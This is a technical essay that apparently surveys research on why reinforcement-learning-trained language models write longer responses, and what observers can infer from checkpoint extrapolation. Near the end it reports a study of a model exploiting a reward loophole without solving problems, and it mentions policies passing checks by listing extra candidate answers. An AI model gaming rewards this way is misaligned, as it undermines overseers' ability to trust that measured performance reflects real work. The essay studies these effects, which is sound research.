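An observer who doesn't know the rule could estimate an unknown length term in the loss along with the reward, but one run would not be enough. In the two-parameter example, a weight of 0.2 on length could come from the loss, the reward, or any mixture of the two, and all of these predict the same parameter changes. A second run with the same reward and a different loss, like the paired runs of GSPO and LUSPO, would help. If the inferred weight on length changed between the runs, the reward could not have caused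 the change.

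## When longer reasoning earns more reward

Responses can also get longer because longer ones are more often correct. A reward for correctness then favours longer responses without measuring length, even if the loss has no length bias.

### How extra tokens raise the chance of a right answer

A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, and every token it writes becomes input for later ones. Writing out intermediate steps lets it break a long calculation into short ones. It can also check a result and start again if it finds a mistake.

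Suppose each attempt at a problem takes 500 tokens and succeeds 30% of the time, and the model can recognise a right answer. Its chance of success rises to 51% with two attempts, 66% with three and 76% with four. If the number of attempts varies between responses, longer responses are right more often. The resulting positive covariance between reward and length causes training to lengthen responses.

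Each further attempt adds less (21 points, then 15, then 10), but it always adds something, and the reward doesn't penalize tokens, so there is no best number of attempts. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this: under a reward that depends only on the outcome, no finite expected stopping time is optimal. Very long responses can therefore arise without a preference for length. But the result can hold only where more thinking always improves accuracy. If accuracy peaked at 5,000 tokens, stopping there would be optimal.

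GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so training also reinforces some tokens that contribute nothing. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a GRPO run on Qwen3-4B-Base with rewards only for correctness and format. Accuracy rose, but the model also wrote more after first reaching the right answer, and much of this extra text was repetition and redundant checking. Longer responses can also earn more reward without better reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Visually Attributable On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that a policy may pass more checks by listing more candidate answers.

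### The length direction in Mistral's checkpoints

*Magistral* (June 2025), Mistral's paper on its first reasoning models, is the most direct study of length and reward across checkpoints. Mistral gave a response 0.1 points for following the required format, 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for keeping to the user's language. The only term that measured length was a penalty of up to 0.1 as a response neared the length cap. Mistral also averaged the loss over all the tokens in a group of responses, to avoid the bias from dividing by each response's length.

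The researchers analysed one run, in which they trained the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3 with reinforcement learning alone. A checkpoint of this model is a list of 24 billion weights, so the run traces a path through a space with 24 billion dimensions. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the checkpoints differ most. The researchers took the top two, $c_1$ and $c_2$, and made new models by moving the final checkpoint $w^*$ along them:

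$$w(\alpha_1,\alpha_2) = w^* + \alpha_1 c_1 + \alpha_2 c_2$$

Each of these perturbed checkpoints answered the same 512 prompts 16 times, for 8,192 responses per checkpoint. Along one direction, which the researchers called a "length" direction, mean reward and mean length rose together until responses began to incur the length penalty and reach the cap.

They then compared mean length with the raw reward, which leaves out the length penalty. For perturbed checkpoints that averaged between 1,500 and 8,000 tokens, the reward grew with the logarithm of length:

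$$R \approx a + b \log L$$

Under this formula, every doubling of length adds the same amount of reward, so going from 1,500 to 3,000 tokens adds as much as going from 3,000 to 6,000. An extra token adds about five times as much reward at 1,500 tokens as at 8,000.

*Magistral* concludes that increasing length is "the main resource" behind the model's improvement, but this experiment can't establish that. The two directions came from the run's own checkpoints, so anything else that changed steadily during training, such as skill at algebra, would also change along them. A perturbed checkpoint that writes twice as much also has different weights, which may raise its score for reasons other than length.

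A better test varies the response length while keeping the model's weights fixed. *Ring-Zero* (2026) comes close with a trillion-parameter model. In the last stage of training, the developers taught it three modes of reasoning, which the user selects through the system prompt. The table gives the model's average response length in each mode and its accuracy on AIME (the American Invitational Mathematics Examination) and HMMT (the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament).

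| Mode | Mean tokens | AIME 2026 | HMMT, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,353 | 68.8% | 52.5% |
| Medium | 8,085 | 90.8% | 74.1% |
| High | 20,817 | 91.4% | 78.4% |

From low to medium mode, each doubling of length added about 12 points on both AIME and HMMT. From medium to high, each doubling added less than half a point on AIME and about 3 on HMMT. Longer reasoning helped a single model a great deal, but the gains shrank faster than they would under a logarithmic relationship. Some of the low mode's deficit may come from its 4,000-token limit, which would have cut off some answers. The developers think a shortage of very long training examples hurt the high mode.

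### How Mistral kept responses growing

Mistral's larger model, Magistral Medium, also learned by reinforcement learning alone. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 26.8% to 73.6%. The developers trained it in stages, and one of their stated aims was to keep response length growing. They therefore raised the length at which the penalty began from 16,000 tokens to 24,000, and later to 32,000. They also made the data harder as the model improved, by adding problems they had earlier filtered out and removing those the model had completely solved. In the system prompt, they told the model to think for "as long as you want".

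The developers therefore caused part of the growth in this run by changing the settings. Growth might have levelled off without those changes, but an observer with only the checkpoints would see responses lengthen through every stage and could attribute all the lengthening to the learner.

The logarithmic curve comes from the other run, so the raised limits do not explain it. The choice of problems may have affected both runs. Mistral began with 699,000 mathematics problems and kept 38,000, after removing those with unusable formats and those its models never solved or solved too easily. The models sometimes solved the remaining problems and sometimes failed, and a check or a second attempt is most likely to help on problems like these. The filtering also removed most of the problems on which extra reasoning makes no difference. An observer would need those problems to find out whether the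 model lengthens its responses only when the extra length helps.

Another of Mistral's experiments suggests that length growth depends on how the reward measures success. For programming problems, the developers compared a reward for passing every test with a reward for the fraction of tests passed. Over 250 steps, responses grew more slowly under the fractional reward, and final accuracy on a programming benchmark was 2% lower. Partial credit may have left the model with less to gain from working through the hardest cases. Neither reward included a bonus for length, but an observer who inferred one from each run would get two different estimates.

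### Where longer reasoning stops paying

In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained three small models many times, varying how training discouraged long responses and how strongly, which produced policies with different average lengths. In most settings, accuracy rose with length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. On the 2024 AIME, the best policy trained from Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per response, while the policy trained without a length penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000.

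For one of the models, the researchers checked whether the longest responses did badly because they hit the token limit. Doubling the evaluation limit to 64,000 tokens did not change the pattern, and neither did comparing runs after equal training time instead of an equal number of steps.

The 2025 AIME was an exception for two of the three models. Their accuracy rose with length over the whole range, from 13.3% to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base and from 27.4% to 35.6% for Qwen3-1.7B. The policies that wrote most therefore did well on this exam, despite doing relatively badly on the previous year's. Nohara and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning could still improve accuracy on the 2025 exam, which was the hardest of their four mathematics benchmarks. Each exam has only 30 problems, so a five-point difference is one or two problems, and the exact position of the peak is uncertain.

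They also found out why accuracy fell. As responses lengthened, the model's most common answer to each problem, taken across many samples, was correct on more and more problems, but individual samples differed from it more often.

Suppose a policy with short responses answers one problem correctly in 90% of samples and another in 10%, and gives the same wrong answer to the second problem in 60% of samples. Its average accuracy is 50%, and its most common answer is right on one of the two problems. A policy with longer responses answers the first correctly in 55% of samples and the second in 40%, and its wrong answers are spread over many different values. Its average accuracy is lower, at 47.5%, but its most common answer is right on both problems.

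The extra length would still help with majority voting. But training usually scores each response separately, so the reward depends on the accuracy of individual samples. If the training problems resembled the 2024 exam, growth from 6,600 to 12,000 tokens would have lowered the reward, and something other than usefulness, such as the loss, must have caused the growth.

A model may not need most of a long correct response to reach its answer. Zhai and colleagues took 1,880 correct responses from four reasoning models, cut each one off after its first step, its second step and so on, and made the model answer immediately. They counted every step after the earliest cut that still led to a correct answer as redundant. By this measure, between 61% and 93% of the steps were redundant, depending on the model and the benchmark. The share was lower on harder problems, but still between 46% and 85%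 at the hardest level.

These figures probably overstate the waste. If a model guesses the right answer after the first step, the rest of its response counts as redundant, even if the guess was lucky or the model had good reason to check it. When GPT-4o-mini, a model without a long reasoning phase, answered from the same partial responses, the redundant share was only 31% to 60%.

### Longer answers to problems already solved

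Training can also lengthen responses to problems that the model always gets right. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Length Shift*, followed a fixed set of such problems through a GRPO run. These problems have zero advantages and so contribute nothing to the update, but the average length of responses to them still rose, on the training set and on problems the model had not trained on. The researchers call this length shift.

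Wu and colleagues trace the growth in length to words such as "wait" and "however", which often introduce a check or a new line of reasoning. As these words became more frequent on both hard and easy problems, responses grew longer, especially on the hard ones. The researchers argue that the model learned to use such words from hard problems and then used them on easy ones too, because the same weights handle both.

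Suppose that each time a model reaches an answer, it writes "wait" with probability 0.2 and spends 200 tokens on a check. It then averages 0.25 checks, or 50 tokens of checking, per response. If training on hard problems raises the probability to 0.5, the average rises to one check, or 200 tokens. The model also spends the extra 150 tokens on easy problems, where its answer was already right and stays right, so the reward doesn't discourage them.

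To reverse the shift, Wu and colleagues changed the scoring only for problems where all 32 sampled responses were correct. They cut off any response more than three standard deviations longer than the average for its problem and rescored it. A response that lost its final answer counted as a failure. The cuts affected fewer than 0.5% of responses, but average length fell throughout training.

A 1.5-billion-parameter model went from 15,498 tokens and 30.0% accuracy on the 2024 AIME to 5,151 tokens and 52.2%. Most of the reduction in length came from the rest of the training recipe, which included a cap of 8,000 tokens. The same recipe without the cuts gave 6,879 tokens and 51.5%, so the cuts themselves shortened responses by about a quarter without lowering accuracy.

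Ring-Zero showed similar growth, which its developers call length inertia. Its responses kept getting longer during training, even on simple questions that it answered correctly at the first attempt. This evidence is a little weaker than Wu and colleagues' because as a model improves, it answers harder questions correctly at the first attempt, so the later questions may have needed more reasoning. Doubling the cap on response length from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average length, while the reward barely improved.

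*Ring-Zero* attributes the growth to a loss that gives every token equal weight. Length stayed flat when the developers divided each response's loss by its length. But Wu and colleagues also divided by length, and their model's responses to easy problems still grew longer, so equal weighting can't be the only cause.

### Shorter reasoning under a process reward

In some runs, responses get shorter while their quality improves. *R²-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied open-ended writing, where existing reasoning models gain little from thinking before they answer. Turning on thinking raised Qwen3-8B's score on WritingBench by 0.8%, while its accuracy on the 2025 AIME mathematics exam rose from 20.9% to 67.3%. The models often checked their work and backtracked on mathematics problems but rarely did so when writing.

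The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3 on 3,000 examples of drafts with criticism and revision. They then trained it with PPO on a reward that had two parts. For the answer reward $R_a$, a judge model compared the final text with a good reference and gave 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. For the process reward $R_p$, a judge examined each passage in which the model criticised its own draft. A passage earned +1 if it found a real problem, proposed a suitable change and led to that change in the final text. Otherwise it earned −1. $R_p$ was the average over these passages, and if the answer at least tied, the total was

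$$R = 0.25\,R_a + 0.75\,R_p$$

The reward penalized useless reflection heavily, although it did not measure length. Suppose a response wins its comparison and contains three useful criticisms, so its total reward is 1. Adding one pointless criticism lowers $R_p$ to 0.5 and the total to 0.625, a loss three times as large as the loss from tying the comparison instead of winning it.

Response length fell during this run but rose in a baseline run that used only the answer reward. However, the baseline started from the original Qwen3-8B, while this run started from the version fine-tuned on drafts and revisions, which may have had more to trim. A more direct comparison is between the process reward and standard reinforcement learning after the same fine-tuning. Liu, Zhang and colleagues report that the process reward cut the length of the model's thinking by 20%, and that the model scored 83.8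 on WritingBench, compared with 82.2 after standard training.

An observer who saw only the response lengths at these checkpoints would infer a preference for brevity. That inference would be as mistaken as inferring a preference for length from a mathematics run, because the reward was for useful revision.

### How an observer could tell a means from an end

Rewards for correctness and for length would rank Mistral's perturbed checkpoints in nearly the same order, which leaves the same ambiguity as with DeepSeek-R1-Zero's checkpoints. Comparing more runs may not resolve it. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports correlations between accuracy and average length of 0.87 across ten separate training runs of one model and 0.97 across six of another. According to the paper, longer reasoning might raise accuracy, better training might lengthen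 reasoning, or a single change in the policy might do both.

The table shows what three kinds of trained model would do where length and success come apart.

| Kind of model | Easy problems | Tasks where extra tokens cannot help | Tokens cost reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses length only where it helps | Brief | Brief, once it can tell | Saves tokens until accuracy would suffer |
| Has a habit of long reasoning | Long | Long | Stays long unless it can suppress the habit |
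| Values length for itself | Long | Long | Gives up some reward to write more |

Results on easy problems are evidence against the first kind of model, at least in its pure form, because both Wu and colleagues and the developers of Ring-Zero saw responses to such problems grow longer without any benefit. These results do not distinguish between the other two kinds.

Tasks where extra tokens cannot help can test the reward if they are used in training, or the trained model if they are used afterward. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports that when a model was trained with ordinary GRPO to answer questions about audio, its responses shrank almost to nothing, because short answers earned the reward without any written reasoning. In the visual task of *Reinforcement Learning with Visually Attributable On-Policy Self-Distillation*, the average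 reward rose from between 0.4 and 0.5 to between 0.65 and 0.75, while length ended about where it started. Responses should have grown in both tasks if rewarding correct answers always amounted to rewarding length. They did not, which supports the view that length in mathematics is a means to correct answers.

Questions that lack necessary information are a good test of what a model has learned in training, because no amount of reasoning can supply the missing information. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models often identify the gap early but then produce long stretches of self-doubt and guesses about what the user meant. A model that used length only where it helped would stop and point out the gap.

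Penalising long responses shows how much of the length was useful. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes a model trained to judge computer code. With no control on length, its median response grew from 22,600 to 29,500 tokens in 50 steps, while the share of attempts that were aborted, nearly all because they ran out of time, rose from 13.6% to 26.6%. When the developers penalised the longest responses, the median fell from 25,900 tokens to 17,200, at which point the average reward peaked at 0.777. As the median fell further, to 12,900, the reward slipped to 0.755. The first 8,700 tokens removed were evidently unnecessary for this task, but some of the next 4,300 were useful for checking the code.

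The effect of a length penalty also depends on which responses it applies to. In a run described in *Residual Advantage* (2026), the reward penalised length only in correct responses. Correct responses stayed below about 4,000 tokens on average, while incorrect ones grew to between 9,000 and 12,000. The incorrect responses probably also came from harder problems, so the penalty may explain only part of the gap.

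### Habit or acquired preference

The growth on easy problems could mean that training has given the model a preference for length, or only that a habit learned on hard problems has carried over to easy ones. To show a preference, the model would have to write more even when doing so lowered its reward. Growth on easy problems cannot show this, because the model earns full reward there whether its answer is long or short.

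The habit is the more likely explanation of length shift. Wu and colleagues saw the same growth under supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses and receives no reward. Training on long examples was enough to lengthen the model's answers to easy problems, so answers can grow longer without the model learning to seek reward or length. The larger increase on hard problems also fits this explanation, because the new behaviour was useful there.

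Responses also became shorter on other tasks, which supports the same conclusion. Wu and colleagues trained only on mathematics, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses to programming problems in one benchmark fell from 13,706 tokens to 6,903, while accuracy rose from 16.4% to 22.6%. In a test of using software tools, Qwen3-4B wrote 1,118 tokens instead of 1,415 but still averaged 3.03 steps and scored about the same. Training seems to have weakened a general tendency to elaborate without changing how the model approached its tasks.

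A preference for length could spread across tasks and disappear with training in the same way. Penalizing length during further training therefore can't settle the question, because it changes the model. The observer could instead leave the weights unchanged, tell the model that long answers lose marks, and give it problems it can solve briefly. If it shortened its answers, that would be evidence against a strong preference for length. If it didn't, it might be accepting lower marks to write more, or it might be unable to suppress the habit.

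Even text that serves no purpose in reasoning may not show a preference for length. In one Ring-Zero experiment, the model solved the problem and then produced endless garbled text, so length rose quickly while the reward stayed flat. The format rule gave credit whether or not the response ended properly, so the model had no incentive to stop. When the developers gave credit only to responses that ended with the end token after the final tag, the garbled text disappeared.

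## What happens to length when real checkpoints are extrapolated

Researchers have extrapolated from an earlier checkpoint of a language model through a later one, producing a model beyond the point where training stopped. If responses grew longer during training, the extrapolated model should write even longer ones. One set of experiments measured response length and found this increase. Most of the others reported accuracy but not response length.

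### Continuing a policy and optimising a reward

Extrapolating the line between two checkpoints produces a new policy directly, without a reward. The observer in T-REX instead fits a reward to the order of the checkpoints and then trains a policy to maximise it. The experiments below all use extrapolation, and none of them fits a reward to the order of language-model checkpoints and trains on it, so they are only indirect evidence about the observer's mistake.

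The two procedures are related. Suppose an observer infers the reward $\lambda \log(\pi_1/\pi_0)$ from two checkpoints, using the formula of Rafailov and colleagues. The observer then optimises that reward starting from the later checkpoint, with a KL penalty of strength $\lambda/\alpha$. The best policy satisfies

$$\log \pi_2(y \mid x) = \log \pi_1(y \mid x) + \alpha\big[\log \pi_1(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)\big] + \text{constant}$$

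This continues a straight line through the log-probabilities of whole responses. But in practice, researchers extrapolate either the model's weights or its logits (the scores it turns into next-token probabilities), and this difference affects response length.

Suppose the early checkpoint stops with probability 1 in 300 at every position and the late one with probability 1 in 500, so the average response grows from 300 to 500 tokens. Extrapolating the logits with $\alpha = 1$ raises the average to about 833 tokens, and optimising the inferred reward with the same $\alpha$ raises it to about 1,500. With $\alpha = 1.5$, the extrapolated policy averages about 1,080 tokens, while the policy that optimises the reward spreads its probability almost evenly over every length up to the cap.

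The gap arises because the inferred reward gives a small amount for every additional token, and the optimal policy accounts for all future rewards, whereas extrapolating the logits changes each token choice separately. Modest length growth in an extrapolated policy therefore doesn't guarantee modest growth in a policy optimized for the inferred reward. Training on a fitted reward can also produce responses, such as pages of filler, that are very different from those of policies on the line between the checkpoints.

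### ExPO and the length-controlled win rate

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, introduced a method called ExPO. It needs two checkpoints of a chat model. The first, with weights $\theta_0$, has been through supervised fine-tuning. The second, $\theta_1$, started from the first and then learned from human or AI preferences, through RLHF or through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. ExPO computes

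$$\theta_2 = \theta_1 + \alpha(\theta_1 - \theta_0)$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, every weight moves half as far again as preference training had moved it.

To explain why this might help, Zheng and colleagues write $\Omega(\theta)$ for how well a model matches human preferences, and $\Delta\theta$ for $\theta_1 - \theta_0$. For a small step,

$$\Omega(\theta_1 + \alpha\,\Delta\theta) \approx \Omega(\theta_1) + \alpha\,\nabla\Omega(\theta_1)\cdot\Delta\theta$$

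The extrapolated model is better if $\Omega$ was still rising along the direction of training when training stopped. They expect this to be common, because the KL penalty keeps a model near its starting point and the reward signal is noisy. But the same approximation applies to any property that changes smoothly with the weights, including average response length. If length was still rising when training stopped, a small extrapolation will lengthen responses too.

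The researchers applied ExPO to twelve public models with 1.8 billion to 70 billion parameters. For each, they tried several values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.5 and kept the value whose responses scored highest with a separate reward model. They then evaluated the models on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a GPT-4 judge compares each response with one from a baseline GPT-4 model. The benchmark gives a raw win rate and a length-controlled one, which adjusts statistically for the judge's tendency to favour longer responses. The table shows six of the twelve models.

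| Model | Raw win rate | Gain in points | Length-controlled win rate | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zephyr-7b-alpha | 6.7% → 10.6% | 3.8 | 10.0% → 13.6% | 3.6 |
| starling-7b-beta | 26.6% → 29.6% | 3.0 | 25.8% → 26.4% | 0.7 |
| llama3-8b-iter | 29.2% → 32.7% | 3.5 | 36.0% → 37.8% | 1.8 |
| internlm2-7b | 20.5% → 28.1% | 7.6 | 18.3% → 22.7% | 4.4 |
| internlm2-20b | 36.1% → 46.2% | 10.1 | 24.9% → 27.2% | 2.4 |
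| tulu-2-dpo-70b | 15.4% → 23.0% | 7.6 | 21.2% → 25.7% | 4.5 |

All twelve models improved on both raw and length-controlled win rate, but the length-controlled gain was always smaller. The average gain was 4.4 points on the raw win rate and 2.1 on the length-controlled one. Controlling for length made almost no difference to the gain for zephyr-7b-alpha, but removed about three quarters of it for internlm2-20b.

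This pattern is consistent with extrapolation usually making responses both better and longer, but it doesn't prove it, because Zheng and colleagues did not report how long the twelve models' responses were before or after extrapolation. The difference between the two gains also doesn't measure how much length contributed, because the adjustment changes the scale of the scores.

### Where ExPO lengthened responses

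Zheng and colleagues did measure length in a set of smaller experiments. They used DPO to train copies of one 7-billion-parameter model on different fractions of UltraFeedback, about 61,000 response pairs judged by GPT-4. The preferred responses averaged 319 tokens and the rejected ones 277. The researchers then extrapolated each trained model, this time searching a much wider range of $\alpha$.

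| Share of the data | Best $\alpha$ | Reward-model score | Gain in raw win rate | Gain in length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 | 3.13 → 4.79 | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| 10% | 8 | 3.59 → 5.82 | 12.0 | 5.8 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 4.37 → 6.08 | 14.2 | 8.4 |
| 40% | 0.5 | 5.30 → 5.80 | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| 100% | 0.3 | 5.66 → 5.81 | 3.3 | 2.8 |

The model trained on 20% of the data ended up best. Extrapolation raised its length-controlled win rate to 21.3%, while the model trained on all the data reached 17.3% without extrapolation and 20.2% with it.

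In the run with 40% of the data, even a very small $\alpha$ made responses much longer, but the reward model's scores did not keep rising. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the trained model had learned to use length as a shortcut, because preferred responses in the data were usually longer. Models trained on 20% of the data with a higher learning rate or for more passes also wrote longer responses at small values of $\alpha$, without a noticeable gain in score. The researchers conclude that ExPO amplifies whatever training changed between the checkpoints, including a bias towards length.

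The runs may differ partly for a simpler reason. More training probably moves the weights further, so the same $\alpha$ would be a larger step for the 40% model than for the 5% model. That could explain why length rose at a smaller $\alpha$ in the 40% model, but not why the extra length brought so little reward.

The best reward-model scores usually came from responses of 500 to 600 tokens, more than one and a half times the 319-token average of the preferred training responses. This happened even though the preferred responses were only 42 tokens longer on average than the rejected ones. The reward model may have contributed to this. Zheng and colleagues chose one that had not been used to train the models, which reduces the risk that the models had learned to exploit it, but a separate reward model can have its own length bias.

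An observer using ExPO would also need some outside way to choose $\alpha$, because the two checkpoints don't determine how far the model keeps improving along the direction between them. Continuing in that direction may not help at all, even when one checkpoint is better than the other. When the researchers extrapolated from one version of a chat model through a newer version trained separately, the result was no better, and extrapolating from a pretrained model through its fine-tuned version made the model worse.

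### Straight lines within a reasoning run

ExPO spans two stages of training. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, found that checkpoints within a single RLVR run often lie close to a straight line. They fitted a line to each weight's value over training and measured the fit with $R^2$, the share of the weight's variation that the line accounts for. Across twelve RLVR runs, with models of 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters and three algorithms, the median $R^2$ was between 0.73 and 0.87. In a run of supervised fine-tuning, it was 0.43.

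The models' outputs changed in a similarly regular way. Wang and colleagues had the starting model write 64 solutions to each of a set of competition problems, then recorded the probability that every later checkpoint assigned to each token in this fixed text. "Wait" and "but" became steadily more probable, while "alternatively" and "earlier" became less probable. Changes were largest and most regular for words that organise an argument. The probabilities of tokens in routine calculations hardly changed.

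Wu and colleagues linked the spread of "wait" to longer responses, so the result suggests that growth in length could also be regular enough to extrapolate. But "alternatively", which can introduce a new attempt, became rarer, so the net effect on length is unclear. The method can't determine the net effect because every checkpoint scored the same text. It shows what the model would be more likely to write at a given point in an old solution, not how much it writes when it generates its own.

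The researchers then extrapolated the logits in a straight line, which gave 44.6% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 41.9% for ordinary training, and 33.3% on the 2025 exam, compared with 31.4%. Extrapolating the weights from checkpoints at steps 0 and 300 also worked at first, but accuracy on the 2024 exam peaked at a predicted step of about 900 and then declined. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to small errors in the estimated slopes, which a long extrapolation magnifies.

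Returning to real training at intervals limited these errors. The researchers alternated 20 steps of reinforcement learning with 100 extrapolated steps, and the model scored above 38% on the 2024 exam after 180 real steps, compared with about 1,100 in ordinary training.

Wang and colleagues capped responses at 32,768 tokens during evaluation but did not report average lengths, so the decline after step 900 could mean that the model reasoned worse, that its responses exceeded the cap, or both. Their runs used only verifiable rewards, and they leave open whether training on a learned reward model is equally linear. This matters here because ExPO's clearest evidence of growing length comes from preference training.

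### Predicting later checkpoints from one direction

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, simplified the prediction further with a method called RELEX. They trained three Qwen models on mathematics with GRPO for 500 steps and saved every checkpoint. A model's weights come in blocks called tensors. For each tensor, RELEX takes the changes from the starting model over the first part of the run and finds the single direction that best accounts for them. It then measures how far the tensor has moved along that direction at each step, fits a straight line to those distances, and continues the line:

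$$\hat W_T = W_0 + (aT + b)\,v$$

Here $W_0$ is the starting tensor, $v$ is the direction, $T$ is the step to predict, and $a$ and $b$ are the slope and intercept of the fitted line.

From the first 15% of training, RELEX produced two models that scored 71.6% and 85.6% on the MATH benchmark, compared with 71.5% and 85.5% for the fully trained versions. For the largest model, RELEX used 20% of training, and the result scored 87.4%, compared with 88.5% for the fully trained version. Adding a fifth or tenth direction per tensor made the results slightly worse, apparently because the extra directions were mostly noise.

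The predictions could also fail badly further out. The table shows accuracy on MATH for some of the predicted checkpoints.

| Model | Accuracy before training | Steps observed | Predicted step 500 | Predicted step 750 | Predicted step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2% | 125 | 70.9% | 71.7% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0% | 125 | 83.7% | 73.8% | 50.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9% | 50 | 84.7% | 57.4% | 22.7% |
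| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9% | 125 | 87.5% | 88.0% | 85.6% |

Two of these models ended up worse than before any training. Wei and colleagues allowed 4,000 tokens per response for the smallest model and 16,000 for the others on this benchmark. They also did not report response lengths. Responses that ran past the limit would have counted as failures, so excessive length is one possible cause of the collapse.

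Even where the predicted accuracy was right, the predicted model differed from the one training produced. Wei and colleagues compared the smallest model's predicted changes with the real ones. At step 100 the average cosine similarity was 0.72, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. By step 500 it had fallen to 0.35, and the predicted change was 2.7 times as large as the real one. If these averages held for every tensor, the predicted model would have moved about 95% of the real distance in the real direction, and about 2.5 times the real distance at right angles to it.

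Two models that far apart can have the same accuracy but differ in other ways, including response length. So even though RELEX reproduced the real run's accuracy, it might not reproduce the run's growth in length.

### Why one direction can carry both length and skill

A single direction in weight space can change both accuracy and length, with nothing to mark it as the direction for either one. Suppose accuracy rises by 10 points and average length by 1,000 tokens over the first 300 steps, and the weights move in a straight line. Every point on that line combines some gain in accuracy with some gain in length. A model with the extra accuracy and the original length may exist, but it lies off the line, so more checkpoints from the same run won't include it. The "length" direction in Mistral's checkpoints presents the same difficulty.

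A result from Wang and colleagues suggests how the two could become joined. They show that, under simplifying assumptions, the GRPO update stays close to a fixed direction:

$$v_R = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\theta_0}(y) \,\big|\, y \text{ is correct}\big]$$

This is the average direction that makes the starting model's correct responses more probable. Every token in those responses contributes to it, so it strengthens their checks, phrasing and stopping points along with their algebra. If correct responses contain more checking than incorrect ones, the direction will tend to promote checking. The result applies only while the model stays near its starting point. It also leaves out clipping and GRPO's division by response length, so the real direction could also affect length because of how the loss is built.

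Extrapolation can then increase length much faster than skill. In the earlier example, a model sometimes writes "wait" after reaching an answer and then uses 200 tokens on a check. The average number of checks equals the odds of writing "wait". If the logits continue in a straight line, each step as large as the change made by training multiplies those odds by four.

| | Probability of "wait" | Average checks | Tokens spent checking |
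|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 | 0.25 | 50 |
| After training | 0.50 | 1 | 200 |
| Extrapolated, $\alpha = 1$ | 0.80 | 4 | 800 |
| Extrapolated, $\alpha = 2$ | 0.94 | 16 | 3,200 |

A linear change in the logits thus produces exponential growth in length, while accuracy cannot exceed 100%. The first few extra checks may catch mistakes, and later ones mostly use up the token limit. This would produce the rise and fall in accuracy that Wang and colleagues observed and fit the sudden growth in length under ExPO. This explanation remains a conjecture for the reasoning runs because nobody reported their lengths.

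Extrapolation can have side effects besides a change in length. ExPO selected $\alpha$ using scores for general helpfulness, yet extrapolation raised zephyr-7b-alpha's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 14.0% to 28.3% and lowered llama3-8b-iter's from 67.3% to 59.6%.

A bias may show up as a change of direction during training. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) report some evidence of this in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a loophole that let it earn reward without solving them, and compared it with a clean run. For each weight matrix, they took the main direction of change at step 20 and again at step 80. In the clean run, these directions had an average similarity of about 0.8. In the run with the loophole, the average was roughly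 0.2 lower, and similarity in the worst layers sometimes fell below 0.1.

Restricting the updates to directions from a short period of clean training delayed the exploit. After two passes through the data, ordinary training had reduced the model's true reward to zero, while the best restricted run kept it at 0.529.

A change of direction may therefore be a sign that a model has switched to a shortcut. A steady direction is much less informative, because a bias present from the first step can leave the direction unchanged. For example, in the earlier invented run where the reward model added 0.002 per token, every update increased length by the same amount. Deng and colleagues capped responses at 512 tokens, so their experiment couldn't have revealed much about length.

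### Endpoints that differ in their reward

The direction between two checkpoints is easier to interpret if the researchers control what differs between them. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, did this with models that write programs for coding competitions. They trained separate models from the same starting checkpoint on the same problems. One model earned its reward by passing only the tests with small inputs, which a slow program can manage. The other had to pass every test, including large ones that a slow program fails by running out of time or memory. They then combined the two sets of weights:

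$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{loose}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{strict}}$$

Values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 mix the two models, and values outside that range extrapolate beyond one or the other. In the main experiment, with a 32-billion-parameter model that could run code while it worked, the share of hard problems solved stayed nearly flat from $\alpha = -0.5$ to $\alpha = 1.5$. As $\alpha$ rose over that range, steadily fewer programs ran out of time or memory and more gave wrong answers.

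Going past the strict model also made correct programs faster. At $\alpha = 2$, they ran 1.14 times as fast on average as the strict model's programs for the same problems, and 1.30 times as fast on problems where the strict model's program took more than a second.

At extreme values in both directions, performance fell because many responses used up their token budget without producing a usable program. This looks more like a model losing its ability to finish properly than a preference for length, though an observer could confuse the two. A direction that represented length should lengthen responses on one side and shorten them on the other. The main results include counts of these failures but not average response lengths, so they don't show whether length also changed in the stable range.

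Although the solve rate stayed stable, 47.2% of the hard problems were solvable at only some of the tested values of $\alpha$. Average length could also stay stable while the lengths of individual responses changed, for example if responses grew on easy problems and shrank on hard ones. Comparing the same prompts across checkpoints would show these changes.

The direction between the loose and strict models was also complicated. In each layer, the ten largest components of the difference accounted for only 10% to 19% of it. This doesn't conflict with RELEX, whose single direction describes how a tensor moves over time. That direction can itself be a complicated pattern across millions of weights that changes several behaviours.

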